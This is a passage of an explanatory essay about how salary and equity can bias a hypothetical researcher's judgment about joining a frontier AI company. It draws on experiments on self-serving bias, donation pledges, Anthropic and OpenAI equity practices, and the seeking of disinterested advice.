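Mara could instead imagine that she doesn't know her own place in the decision. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls proposed that people look for fair principles by imagining that they don't know whether they are rich or poor, healthy or ill, which he called choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested the idea on particular dilemmas in seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 people.

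Suttie (2019), in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, describes two experiments. In one, participants decided whether to take a hospital patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims. Half first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people, and they were more likely to save the nine. In the other, Americans chose between a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India and a charity that would cure one in the United States, knowing that one participant's choice would direct a real $200 donation. Those who first imagined they might be any of the three patients chose the Indian charity more often.

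The researchers also tested whether the effect came from impartiality or would follow from any exercise with probabilities. In a dilemma about a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians, some participants imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and others a 9 in 10 chance. Those who had imagined the impartial odds of 1 in 10 were later more willing to sacrifice the passenger. Thinking about probabilities is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, though the 9 in 10 odds may have pushed the other group towards saving the passenger.

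In a later study, some participants had more of a personal interest in the answer. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who arrived first. Among 414 people, 53 percent of those who went straight to the question said yes, compared with 66 percent of those who first imagined an equal chance of being either patient. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,256 people and found a smaller difference, 53 percent against 61. This time they also compared age groups:

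| Age of participant | Said yes without the veil | Said yes after the veil |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The gap between young and old disappeared, as one would expect if the veil had removed self-interest. But the veil group included only 37 people over 60 after the researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension check. With everyone included, the last figure in the table falls to 55 percent. There is also no agreed right answer. Older people may sincerely believe in first come, first served, so making their answers match those of the young didn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate.

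People reasoning behind a veil of ignorance don't always agree. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* summarises a laboratory experiment in which prompting people to state their moral views behind a veil made them less selfish but pushed their judgments of fairness further apart.

To use the veil, Mara would imagine that she could be anyone affected by her decision. If that means all eight billion people alive, she has almost no chance of being the one who gets the salary, so she would judge the decision by how her joining affects the risk. A one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would amount to eight expected deaths, and an equal decrease would prevent eight. The participants in the oxygen experiment knew how many people each choice would save, but Mara has to estimate even whether her work would do good or harm, and the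 salary may already have influenced that estimate.

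## The lower-pay test and how money shapes belief

Mara can also use the lower-pay test, in which she imagines that the company is offering $200,000 for the same job instead of $600,000, and asks whether her argument for joining would still persuade her. She chooses $200,000 because the nonprofit pays that much, so money would give her no reason to prefer either job. If she imagined $100,000, the nonprofit would pay more, which might bias her toward refusing.

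### Taking the job and believing the argument

Mara could easily confuse this test with the question of whether she would take the job at the lower salary. Most people wouldn't do their current job for a third of the pay, and that doesn't mean they are deceiving themselves. Mara might think joining would be slightly better for the world, but only a lot of money would make up for the long hours. She would then refuse the job at $200,000 while finding the argument for it just as convincing. Or she might take it at $200,000 because she loves the work, while admitting that the argument no longer convinced her. Loving the work would be a poor reason to build something dangerous, but she wouldn't be rationalizing.

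It therefore helps to answer with probabilities instead of a decision. Mara can write down how likely each of her four premises seems now and how likely it would seem if the job paid $200,000. If she sees a 75 percent chance that she would be more careful than the runner-up, but suspects she would have said 55 percent at the lower salary, she has to explain the difference.

### Whether the argument behind the test works

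The reasoning behind the test is short:

1. An argument about what is good for the world doesn't become stronger when the salary rises.
2. Mara's argument persuades her at $600,000 and wouldn't persuade her at $200,000.
3. So the pay is doing some of the persuading.

The first premise has exceptions, because a salary can change the facts or be evidence about them. If the company really cut the pay to $200,000, the runner-up might lose interest, and Mara would have good reason to doubt that someone else would take the job. A company that pays $600,000 for someone to find faults in its models may be serious about fixing them. A high salary would also let Mara save enough to leave without another job lined up, which would make her promise to quit more believable, though her unvested shares would have the opposite effect.

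She can avoid most of these complications by imagining that only her own take-home pay changes. The company still advertises the job at $600,000 and pays her colleagues accordingly, but a tax on her alone takes $400,000 of her pay each year. The runner-up still wants the job as much and the company is just as serious, so her first three premises should be as likely as before.

A more serious objection is that donated pay is part of the good a job does. Suppose Mara plans to give the extra $400,000 a year to research on AI risk. Her argument then gets stronger as the salary rises, and failing at $200,000 doesn't make it a rationalization. But none of her four premises is about donations. If she needs donations to justify the job, she is making a new argument, and she has to compare the good the money would do with the harm her work might do.

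She can still test the new argument by imagining that the company pays her $200,000 and sends the other $400,000 straight to the same research. The research gets the same amount either way. She loses only the chance to change her mind and keep the money, and some of the credit for giving it. If the job now seems harder to justify, something besides the donations had helped persuade her.

The second premise is harder to establish, because Mara has to predict what she would believe in a different situation. She may say the argument would persuade her at any salary because an honest person would want that to be true of herself. She might also be right that it wouldn't persuade her at $200,000, but only because she would never have given a job at that salary much thought. In that case, the higher salary led her to consider the argument but didn't make her less critical of it.

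A failed test shows, at most, that the pay has affected her confidence. The argument may still be sound, and she should recheck the premise whose probability changed most. A pass is less informative, because prestige and interesting work may be influencing her instead, and she may have predicted her own reaction wrongly.

Someone inclined to refuse can imagine the two salaries swapped. If the nonprofit paid $600,000 and the company $200,000, would Mara find the case against joining more convincing than she does now? If so, money is affecting her view of that case too.

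### Experiments on stakes and belief

The test is useful only if pay can change what people believe, not just what they do. Several experiments suggest that having a stake in the answer changes people's beliefs, though most used stakes other than a salary.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer used the lawsuit over the car and the motorcycle. Some people learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others learned afterward. Pairs who knew their roles while reading were more likely to end in deadlock. The researchers' explanation was that people who know their side interpret the facts in its favour as they read, and then find the other side's demands unreasonable. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same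 results.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded from this line of research that the bias comes from how people evaluate information. They also found it outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared what people said publicly with what they judged privately. An affiliation with an interested party influenced both, even when people had clear incentives to be objective. Because the public and private judgments were consistent, the researchers inferred that people believed their own biased assessments and were not just exaggerating for strategic reasons.

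Accounting is probably the largest profession to have worried about this, since companies pay the auditors who check their books. After a series of financial scandals in the United States, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. It holds that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The theory would also describe an AI researcher whose standards slip a little with each release, but it explains the scandals and doesn't measure how often this happens.

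Money isn't necessary for the effect. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where experienced debaters are randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion. Before the debate started, the debaters had already become more confident in their assigned position, and their beliefs about relevant facts had shifted to favour it. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

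Mara may be in a similar position before anyone mentions a salary. Interviewers will probably ask her why she wants to work at the company, and she will have to argue for one side. By the time an offer arrives, she may have rehearsed the case for joining half a dozen times without ever rehearsing the case against it. The lower-pay test wouldn't detect this influence, because she would have given the same interview answers if the job had paid $200,000.

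### Judging before learning what one will gain

In the experiment closest to Mara's problem, people could earn a small commission for giving bad advice. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) asked online participants to recommend one of two products to a client who knew nothing about either. Product A had a 60 percent chance of paying the client $2, so it was worth $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80 percent chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40 percent chance. Before the advisor got a clue about its quality, Product B was therefore also worth $1.20 on average.

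The clue was a single random draw from product B, either $2 or nothing. A draw of nothing is three times as likely if B is bad, so it raises the chance that B is bad from 50 to 75 percent and lowers B's average value to $1.00. A draw of $2 raises B's average value to about $1.33. Each advisor also earned 15 cents for recommending one particular product. An advisor with a commission on B who drew nothing could earn 15 cents by recommending B, which would cost the client 20 cents on average.

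The researchers randomly varied whether advisors learned about the commission before or after seeing the clue, but all of them knew both before making a recommendation. When the clue and the commission pointed to different products, 79 percent of those who learned about the commission first recommended the product that paid the commission, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the clue first. When the two pointed to the same product, the order made no reliable difference.

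An advisor who decides to take the 15 cents at the client's expense is selfish but isn't rationalizing, just as someone can take a job for the money without believing an argument because of it. That advisor would presumably do the same in either order, so the gap of 17 percentage points must come from something that depends on the order. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia think that people who already know their commission give less attention to an unwelcome clue.

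The advisors' beliefs partly support this explanation. Advisors changed their estimates of B's quality less when the clue conflicted with the commission than when the two agreed. But those who chose to see the commission first, and did, also learned less from welcome clues, which suggests that some of the effect is ordinary inattention to whatever comes second. There was only weak evidence that they used the distraction to ignore unwelcome clues in particular.

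The size of the gap is also uncertain. Only 213 advisors faced a conflict, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 29 points. The result agrees with an earlier experiment on advice, "Bribing the Self" (2020), in which learning about a commission before judging the options also mattered. But Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also co-wrote that paper, so the two results aren't independent. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2025), in *An experimental investigation of lobbying and bribes*, found that both bribes and lobbying distorted the decisions of referees judging whether workers had earned a bonus.

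Most of the problem remained even when advisors judged first, since 62 percent still recommended the product that paid them. Judging first also helped only if there was a real delay before they saw the commission. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia put the clue and the commission on the same screen, advisors behaved much like those who had seen the commission first. If Mara reads the job description with the offer letter next to it, she is probably less protected too.

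It's hard to know how this carries over from 15 cents to $1.6 million. Multiplying the stakes by 10 or 100 in related versions of the game didn't significantly change the effect of the order, but these versions had only a few hundred advisors in total, and the largest commission was about $15. Mara's question is also much vaguer than the value of a product. Earlier research that Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cite found that people behave more selfishly when a situation is ambiguous enough to offer excuses, so she may find it easier to fool herself than the advisors did.

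### Who chooses to judge first

A check that people can decline helps only those who use it, so Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let several thousand other advisors choose whether to see the clue or learn about their commission first. When the choice was free, 45 percent of ordinary online participants and 55 percent of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law chose to see the clue first. One participant wanted to learn about the commission later "so that I wasn't tempted to make a decision out of greed".

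When seeing the clue first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 30 percent of advisors paid for it. When seeing the commission first cost the same, 41 percent paid. Some of these choices might be explained by curiosity or wanting to know the rules. But advisors who had given more selfish advice in a separate task were more likely to want to see the commission first. And when the commission was one cent, only 13 percent gave up money to see it first, so the preference seems to depend partly on having something to gain.

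The researchers let most advisors see the commission and judge in the order they had chosen, but gave some the opposite order, which separates the effect of the order from differences between the people who choose each one. Among advisors who got their choice, those who had wanted to see the commission first gave self-serving advice about 20 percentage points more often than those who had wanted to judge first. There was no gap among advisors who didn't get their choice.

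As a rough estimate, suppose that wanting to see the commission first adds a fixed number of points to the rate of self-serving advice, and that actually seeing it first adds another fixed number. The two effects add up to 20 points among advisors who got their choice and cancel out among the others, so each must be about 10 points. On these assumptions, a well-meaning advisor who learned about the commission too early was about as self-serving as a less scrupulous one who had to judge first.

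That is discouraging for Mara if she hopes good intentions will be enough, but more encouraging for anyone designing a hiring process, because judging first also helped people who hadn't wanted to. Third parties seem to understand that judging first helps. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia paid them according to how well the client did, they were more likely to make the advisor judge first than when they profited from the advisor's commission.

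### An assessment written before the offer

The lower-pay test is therefore stronger if the person writes the assessment before learning what the job pays. Mara would do this before her first interview, when she has not yet rehearsed reasons for joining. She would give each premise a probability and note what evidence would change it.

Suppose she wrote in January that she was 50 percent sure the company was safer than its rivals, and that she would become more confident if she learned that its safety team had delayed a release. In March, after receiving the offer, she is 75 percent sure. If an interviewer told her about such a delay and she has confirmed it, she has a good reason for the change. If all she has learned since January is that the people are friendly and the pay is $600,000, she should go back to 50 percent.

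This version replaces a guess about what she would have believed with a record of what she did believe. But even before she saw a figure, Mara surely knew that frontier AI companies pay well, so she could delay learning only the exact sum. People who expect an offer may also write a generous assessment in January for the same reasons they would in March. She would be better off writing the assessment before she considers applying.

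It is too late for Mara, since she already has the offer. The nearest substitute would be something she wrote about the company for another purpose, such as an email to a friend last year. Otherwise she has to imagine the lower salary, or find a way to accept it.

### Jay Bailey's promise

Jay Bailey was wondering whether to join a frontier AI company's safety team to reduce the risk of human extinction. He compared joining an AI company to an animal advocate joining a meat producer, and he gave up the extra money before he had an offer. One of his worries was that he thought incentives affected him less than they affect most people, and that most safety researchers who join such companies probably think the same about themselves.

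He therefore promised himself and several people close to him that, if he took such a job, he would donate any pay above what he would have earned in a less lucrative one. He saw this as a precaution and didn't think he needed it. At the time he was applying for a few jobs, including one at a frontier company. He says his intuitive interest in that job fell sharply almost immediately after he made the promise.

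This surprised him, because he already had enough money, chose to live well below his means, and hadn't been offered a specific sum. Before the promise, he hadn't noticed that he was attracted by the money. Even afterwards, he noticed it only when he compared the job with and without the extra pay, not when he thought about the job on its own. He now advises everyone considering such a job in order to reduce extinction risk to make the same promise, though he accepts that some people may really be indifferent to money. He has also given people permission to ask him, even in front of others, whether he is keeping his promise.

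One person's account can't show how common this is. People who made a similar promise and felt no different would have had little reason to write about it. Bailey also couldn't know how he would have felt without the promise. Telling his friends about a conflict of interest may have made the job feel slightly shameful, or he may have been losing interest anyway. The timing makes the second explanation less likely, but his description of a feeling can't rule it out.

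Bailey's story is better evidence about whether he would want the job at lower pay than about whether he would believe the argument for taking it. He says he became less interested in the job, not that he found the argument less convincing. A job that pays less is less attractive, and noticing this involves no self-deception.

But he had thought that the money hardly mattered to him, and it evidently did. If his report is accurate, this one case shows that a frugal person who feels indifferent to money can be wrong about that. The report is somewhat more credible because he hadn't expected the result and had nothing obvious to gain from it. If he was wrong about what attracted him to the job, he could also have been wrong about what made its justification seem strong. He didn't observe that second mistake, so it remains an inference.

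His experience also weakens the case for relying on an assessment written before the offer, because the prospect of more money had already attracted him before he had a specific figure.

### Imagining lower pay and arranging it

No experiment appears to have directly tested the imagined version of the lower-pay test. In related studies by Lord and Spamann, reminders to be fair or neutral had little effect. But people who imagined that they could be anyone in a medical dilemma changed their answers, so imagining a different position can affect a judgment.

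Researchers could fairly easily check whether the lower-pay test works. They could tell every advisor in the commission game about the commission first, then ask half of them what they would think of the product if they earned nothing for recommending it. If the exercise works, that half's advice should be closer to the advice of people who judged the product before learning about the commission. Until someone tries this, the main argument for the lower-pay test is that it takes five minutes and sometimes produces an uncomfortable answer.

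Imagining a pay cut is probably a weaker test than taking one. While Mara imagines earning $200,000, she still expects to earn $600,000. She can say the argument would persuade her anyway without giving anything up, and that answer lets her keep the money with a clear conscience. The advisors who saw the clue and the commission together had a similar problem, since they couldn't judge the product without knowing what they stood to gain. Mara might do a little better, though, because she is trying to set the money aside and they weren't.

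If she actually gives up the difference, for instance by promising to donate it, her answer no longer affects whether she becomes rich. She can then find out how she feels at $200,000, as Bailey did, rather than having to predict it. She should make the promise before she decides, and before she spends weeks imagining what she would do with the money.

Even then, giving up the money wouldn't automatically correct beliefs Mara formed while she expected to keep it. The people in the lawsuit experiment who knew their roles seem to have slanted the facts as they read them, and nobody tested whether removing the stake afterward would have changed their interpretation. After making the promise, Mara would have to go through her four premises again. She should start with the evidence she dismissed most quickly.

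## Donating the surplus, pledging equity and divesting

A promise like Bailey's is one way for Mara to give up the extra money. She could also sign a binding pledge, put her shares into a charitable fund, ask for cash instead of shares, or sell the shares as they vest. Which of these helps depends on whether she worries about gaining from a higher share price, changing her mind later, or staying too long because more shares are about to vest.

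### What each arrangement removes

Suppose Mara works at the company for four years. Her shares vest at $300,000 a year and the price holds, so she ends up with shares worth $1.2 million. If the company then halves in value because it holds back a dangerous model, she would lose $600,000, ignoring tax, if she had kept all her shares. That potential loss could bias her judgment of whether the model is dangerous.

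An informal promise to donate everything above the nonprofit's salary would cover all the shares and another $100,000 a year in cash. If she keeps the promise, charities bear the whole $600,000 loss. But she can break it, so the promise removes her own stake only to the extent that she expects to keep her word.

A legally binding pledge takes away that choice for the shares it covers. The Anthropic employee who doubted that his equity affected him has made a binding pledge to give half his shares to charity. He now thinks this may have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good and the pledge doesn't allow them. Mara would run the same risk, since she couldn't change her pledge if she later thought it was a mistake.

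A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor permanently gives it money or shares, usually gets the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive grants. Even after giving up her shares, Mara would have less to direct to charities if their price fell before the fund sold them, and the fund might hold them for years.

She could also refuse equity. The company might then pay her the same amount in cash, or only $300,000 a year. Either way, the share price would no longer affect her wealth, though she would still lose a good salary by resigning. Selling has the same effect, but only for shares that have vested. If she had sold all her vested shares after two years, she would still be expecting another $600,000 in shares, and would lose $300,000 if the price halved.

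Living on the lower salary helps with what 80,000 Hours calls "golden handcuffs", the pay that keeps people in jobs they think they should leave. If Mara spends only what the nonprofit would pay her, she can afford to move there at any time. It doesn't remove her stake in the share price, and she would still be sorry to lose the shares.

| What Mara does with the $1.2 million in shares | Her own loss if the price halves | Charities' loss |
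|---|---|---|
| Keeps them, however little she spends | $600,000 | $0 |
| Promises them all to charity and keeps the promise | $0 | $600,000 |
| Makes a binding pledge of half | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Moves them all to a fund that holds them | $0 | $600,000 |
| Took cash instead, or sold them all before the fall | $0 | $0 |

### A donor's interest in the share price

If Mara pledges her shares, she no longer gains when the price rises, but the charities she cares about still do. An employer that matches donations increases her interest in a higher price. According to an Anthropic employee who helps colleagues plan their giving, the company adds three shares for each one that relatively early staff pledge, on up to half their equity. Later staff get one for one, on up to a quarter. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, found the same ratios in documents that Anthropic filed for its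 stock-market listing in November 2026, and reported that about half the staff take part.

On the later terms, Mara could pledge $300,000 of her shares and the company would add another $300,000. If the price halved, she would lose $450,000 on the shares she kept and charities would lose $300,000. On the early terms, she would pledge $600,000 and the company would add $1.8 million. If the price halved, she would lose $300,000 and charities would lose $1.2 million, a total of $1.5 million, compared with $600,000 if she had never pledged anything. Someone who cares about a charity's money as much as her own would have more reason to protect the share price after pledging than before.

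Anthropic employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares, according to an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that Canelakes cites. The company has also put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit. TechCrunch valued all three together at $156 billion soon after trading began. Two trading days later the share price had fallen, which by Canelakes's calculation reduced the total by $12 billion. The board may also give the fund another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline, so growth could increase both the number of shares in the fund and their value.

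The employee with the binding pledge had considered this problem. He thought his own shares made little difference, because other employees would give far larger sums to similar causes. He estimated that if he owned no shares, he would still have 99 percent as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a good defence of his pledge, but it makes the general problem worse, because anyone whose favourite causes depend on Anthropic's donors also has a reason to want the company to succeed, even if they have never worked there.

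Mara's salary at the nonprofit may also depend on an AI company's share price if the nonprofit's donors hold shares in one. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises TechCrunch's reporting that much of the money will probably go to effective altruism groups, which try to do the most good per dollar, and to AI safety research. Mara should ask who funds the nonprofit before treating its offer as the disinterested choice.

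If Mara's donations would pay for useful research, that is a real benefit of taking the job, and she can weigh it against the harm. Wanting money for good causes becomes a bias only when it affects her answer to a different question, such as whether a model passed its safety tests.

A donor can remove this interest as well by turning the shares into cash. Manifold Markets hosts a proposal under which an employee would swap pledged shares with an outside donor who has cash to give. The employee's charity would get the money immediately, and the outside donor would bear any later fall in the price. The interest would then belong to the outside donor, who has no say over how the company trains or tests its models. A fund could do much the same by selling shares as soon as it received them.

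### What companies allow

Mara can't always choose freely among these arrangements, because employees of a private company usually need its permission to sell or give away shares. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reported that OpenAI let current and former staff donate vested equity in November 2025, long after they first asked, and gave them little time to decide.

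In 2025, Anthropic let staff who had been there for two years sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described plans for another sale the following February. After the stock-market listing, most holders can't sell for up to 180 days. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

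A chance to sell shares can lead employees to increase their stake in the company. The employee who helps colleagues with their giving believed that many of them had used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise more stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). For tax reasons, this greatly increased what they could later donate if the price rose. They may well have done it out of generosity, but it also gave them a larger financial interest in the company's success.

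A public pledge can also be weaker than it sounds. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that all seven of Anthropic's founders were pledging 80 percent of their wealth, a total then estimated at about $21 billion. Canelakes points out that Anthropic's own filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that by October the rise in the founders' shares had nearly quadrupled the value of the pledge. At the November listing price, it was worth $112 billion.

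If the founders keep their 80 percent pledges, they will still have about $28 billion in shares at the listing price, or $4 billion each on average. If the price then halved, the average founder would lose $2 billion. That probably wouldn't change how any of them lives, but they would still have a financial interest in the share price.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. KSL reports that they moved their whole stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, though they presumably still care how much the nonprofit will have to spend.

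### Carlsmith's reasons for taking equity

When a commenter challenged Joe Carlsmith for accepting equity in Anthropic, he said that owning shares could lead an employee to misjudge the danger, or to see it clearly and still prefer to keep the money. Carlsmith agreed that refusing equity would help a good deal with both problems, although someone with only a salary might also keep quiet to protect it.

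He weighed this against the size of the sum. He could donate much of it, and he also valued the security, the freedom to choose later jobs and fund his own projects, and the ability to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons weren't altruistic. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and give the shares up later if his influence grew or the arguments changed. He also meant to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or cope with a fall in its share price.

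Because he admits that he wants some of the money for his family's security, he doesn't have to rationalize keeping his shares as best for the world. Mara could be as candid by listing what she would buy with the $1.6 million.

The weak part of Carlsmith's plan is that he will keep his shares "for now" and review the decision later. Shares are easiest to give up before they vest, when they are still only a prospect. By the time he reviews the decision, he may own much more, and most of the colleagues he consults will own shares too. He named the kinds of change that might persuade him to divest, but not how large a change it would take. He acknowledged that even unvested shares give him a conflict of interest.

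One commenter cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about the other employee doing so, because Carlsmith might later hold a position where people needed to see that he was independent. 80,000 Hours says governments and outside evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a stake in a company they oversee. Inside the company, though, owning shares can be an advantage. Another commenter imagined an employee arguing for a costly safety measure by telling colleagues that it would hurt his equity as much as theirs. This might make him more persuasive without improving his judgment.

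### Paying safety staff without equity

If owning shares biases the people who test for danger, a company could stop giving shares to its safety staff. But many capable researchers care somewhat about safety and also about money, and some of them would choose a job making models more powerful if it came with shares and a safety job didn't. The company's safety researchers would have less of a conflict of interest, but there might be fewer of them, or they might be less capable.

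Carlsmith made this argument about safety staff who are paid substantially less than their colleagues. It is weaker if the company replaces the shares with an equal amount of cash. But people who expect the company to grow won't consider the two equal. In 2025 Anthropic bought back employees' shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and in November 2026 it listed at about $1.5 trillion. Someone who took cash at the earlier price would have missed most of that rise. A company could avoid the imbalance by paying everyone in cash, though it might then lose people to rivals that offer shares.

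The objection concerns company policy, and an individual can't use it as easily. If a safety researcher would take the job with or without equity, giving up the equity doesn't leave the job unfilled. Carlsmith separates what he should do from what rule would be best for everyone. Mara can't use the argument at all, because the company wants her to build its models.

### When leaving costs money

Owning vested shares doesn't always make someone free to speak. 80,000 Hours recounts that, until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreements existed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry.

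Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left that spring and refused to sign. He expected to lose his vested shares as a result, which he said made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't cancel anyone's vested equity, so he kept them. But he refused believing he would lose them, which is good evidence that he valued being able to speak more than the money.

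A pledge would have given him little protection. If he had promised the shares to charity, the charities would have lost them when he refused to sign. He might even have found it harder to refuse, because signing would have looked like a sacrifice for a good cause.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares began to vest. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that employees' shares begin to vest at six months. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he joined because of the company's reputation for safety, moved from training models to safety research a week before he resigned, and said the financial cost barely affected his decision. His account is more credible than most of its kind because he acted on it.

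He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answers the suspicion that his warnings about AI are advertising, although he still owns OpenAI shares and so has an interest in a rival. It doesn't show that his warning is right. He also told her that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead to.

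Mara would face the strongest temptation to stay just before a vesting date. Suppose she decides to resign two months before her first $300,000 in shares vests. By waiting, she would receive $350,000 for two months of work, including $50,000 in salary. She could easily persuade herself that two months can't matter. If she had pledged the shares, she could tell herself that she was staying for the charities. Of the arrangements she might make, only refusing equity removes the vesting date.

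### Whether giving up a stake improves judgment

The evidence on this is thin. Bailey's promise changed how much he wanted a job, but he didn't report that it changed his judgment. In Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments, advisors kept their commissions, so the results don't show whether they would have given better advice if a charity had received the money.

The debaters who came to believe their assigned side had no salary or shares at stake, so pledging equity may not prevent rationalization. Mara might find reasons to trust the company as readily for a charity's sake as for her own. A charity might even give her a better excuse, because she would probably feel ashamed of ignoring a bad test result to protect her savings but could feel public-spirited ignoring it to protect research funding. This is a guess that would need to be tested with people who have pledged real shares.

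Governments often require officials to sell investments that their decisions could affect, and many medical institutions limit researchers' financial stakes in companies whose drugs they are testing. These rules remove an obvious motive for bias and give outsiders a reason to trust the result. It is harder to tell whether they improve judgment, because nobody can observe what the same official would have decided while still owning the shares, and people who accept jobs under such rules may care less about money to begin with.

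The case for giving up a stake therefore depends mostly on the evidence that stakes bias people. Mara doesn't need to wait for better studies, but she should choose the arrangement that leaves her with the least financial motive.

If the company agrees to pay her entirely in cash, she can give away $400,000 a year, or $1.6 million over four years, and neither she nor her charities will depend on the share price. If she takes the shares and gets a match on the later terms, she can give $1.9 million at today's price, but $1.5 million of that will rise and fall with the company. She has to decide whether the extra $300,000 for the charities is worth having a reason to hope, every time she tests or improves a model, that nothing will delay its release.

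## Seeking advice from people with nothing to gain

Even if Mara gives up her shares, she will have other reasons to want the job, so she could also consult a disinterested adviser, someone who gains no money, status or vindication from either answer. Few people who know enough about frontier AI companies to advise her are disinterested.

### Where an adviser's interest comes from

Financial interests are the easiest to check. A friend at the company probably owns shares in it and may earn a bonus for referring Mara. The nonprofit's director has a job to fill. If she has a partner, that person would share the $600,000.

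Social ties are harder to spot. A former classmate at the company might want to work with Mara again, while a friend whose whole circle distrusts the companies might find it awkward to have encouraged her. Other advisers have taken public positions. A campaigner who has spent years telling people never to take these jobs would look inconsistent if he told Mara to take one, and so would an employee who wrote an essay about why he joined and then advised her to refuse.

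Current employees know the most about the company. 80,000 Hours expects most of them to be honest about the good they think it does, but the company chose them partly because they believe in it. Mara could get a biased picture even if everyone she asks is honest, because people who doubted the company often turned it down or have already left.

80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Amodei owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mara therefore shouldn't treat 80,000 Hours as neutral between Anthropic and its critics, though the footnote doesn't show that this tie influenced its guide, which advises against most jobs at these companies unless the applicant has great trust in the leadership.

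A retired engineer from another industry might have no stake in Mara's answer, but he might also know nothing about how AI companies decide what to release. He would then have to rely on her description, and if it were slanted, his impartiality wouldn't help much.

### Two advisers with opposite interests

Mara may therefore do better with two well-informed advisers who want opposite answers, such as a researcher at the company and a campaigner against it. Suppose a supposedly neutral adviser estimates a 60 percent chance that the company is safer than its rivals. If he has a bias she doesn't know about, she can't tell whether his figure is too high or too low. If the researcher says 60 percent and the campaigner says 45, and each is probably leaning towards their own side, a fair figure is likely to lie between the two.

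Each adviser's concessions may be even more useful. If the researcher admits that nobody at Mara's level has ever delayed a release, she has good reason to believe him, since he would rather it weren't true. For the same reason, she can trust a campaigner who admits that the company's safety team does valuable work.

This works only when the two advisers' interests are opposed on the question Mara asks. Both might exaggerate how powerful AI will soon become, the researcher because it makes his work seem important and the campaigner because it makes his warnings seem urgent. They might also disagree so much that their answers give her little guidance. If one says 90 percent and the other 10, she can side with whichever she prefers, so she should ask both what evidence would change their minds and look for it.

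### How people discount advice

Even good advisers can't help someone who doesn't listen. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people give advice too little weight compared with their own opinion. *Seeking advice*, a later paper, calls this the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice to revise their judgments. The 2000 paper also found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

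*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) tested whether people use advice better when they have no opinion of their own. In the study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. Half knew what each food was, made a first estimate, and then saw five estimates by other people. The rest saw a letter in place of each food's name, along with six estimates by other people.

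Students who knew the food were off by 91 calories on average at first and by 76 after seeing the advice. They kept their first estimate 52.5 percent of the time. Students who didn't know the food were off by 66 calories, though they were less confident. Averaging the six estimates would have reduced the error to about 55. Students who knew the food had six estimates available, including their own, but did about as well as someone who averaged two chosen at random.

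In a second experiment, the researchers didn't ask for a first estimate, but students who knew the food still did worse. They had presumably formed an opinion without being asked. In a third, students made an estimate from the advice alone, then learned what the food was and could revise it. They changed their answers about 80 percent of the time but stayed more accurate than students who had known the food all along.

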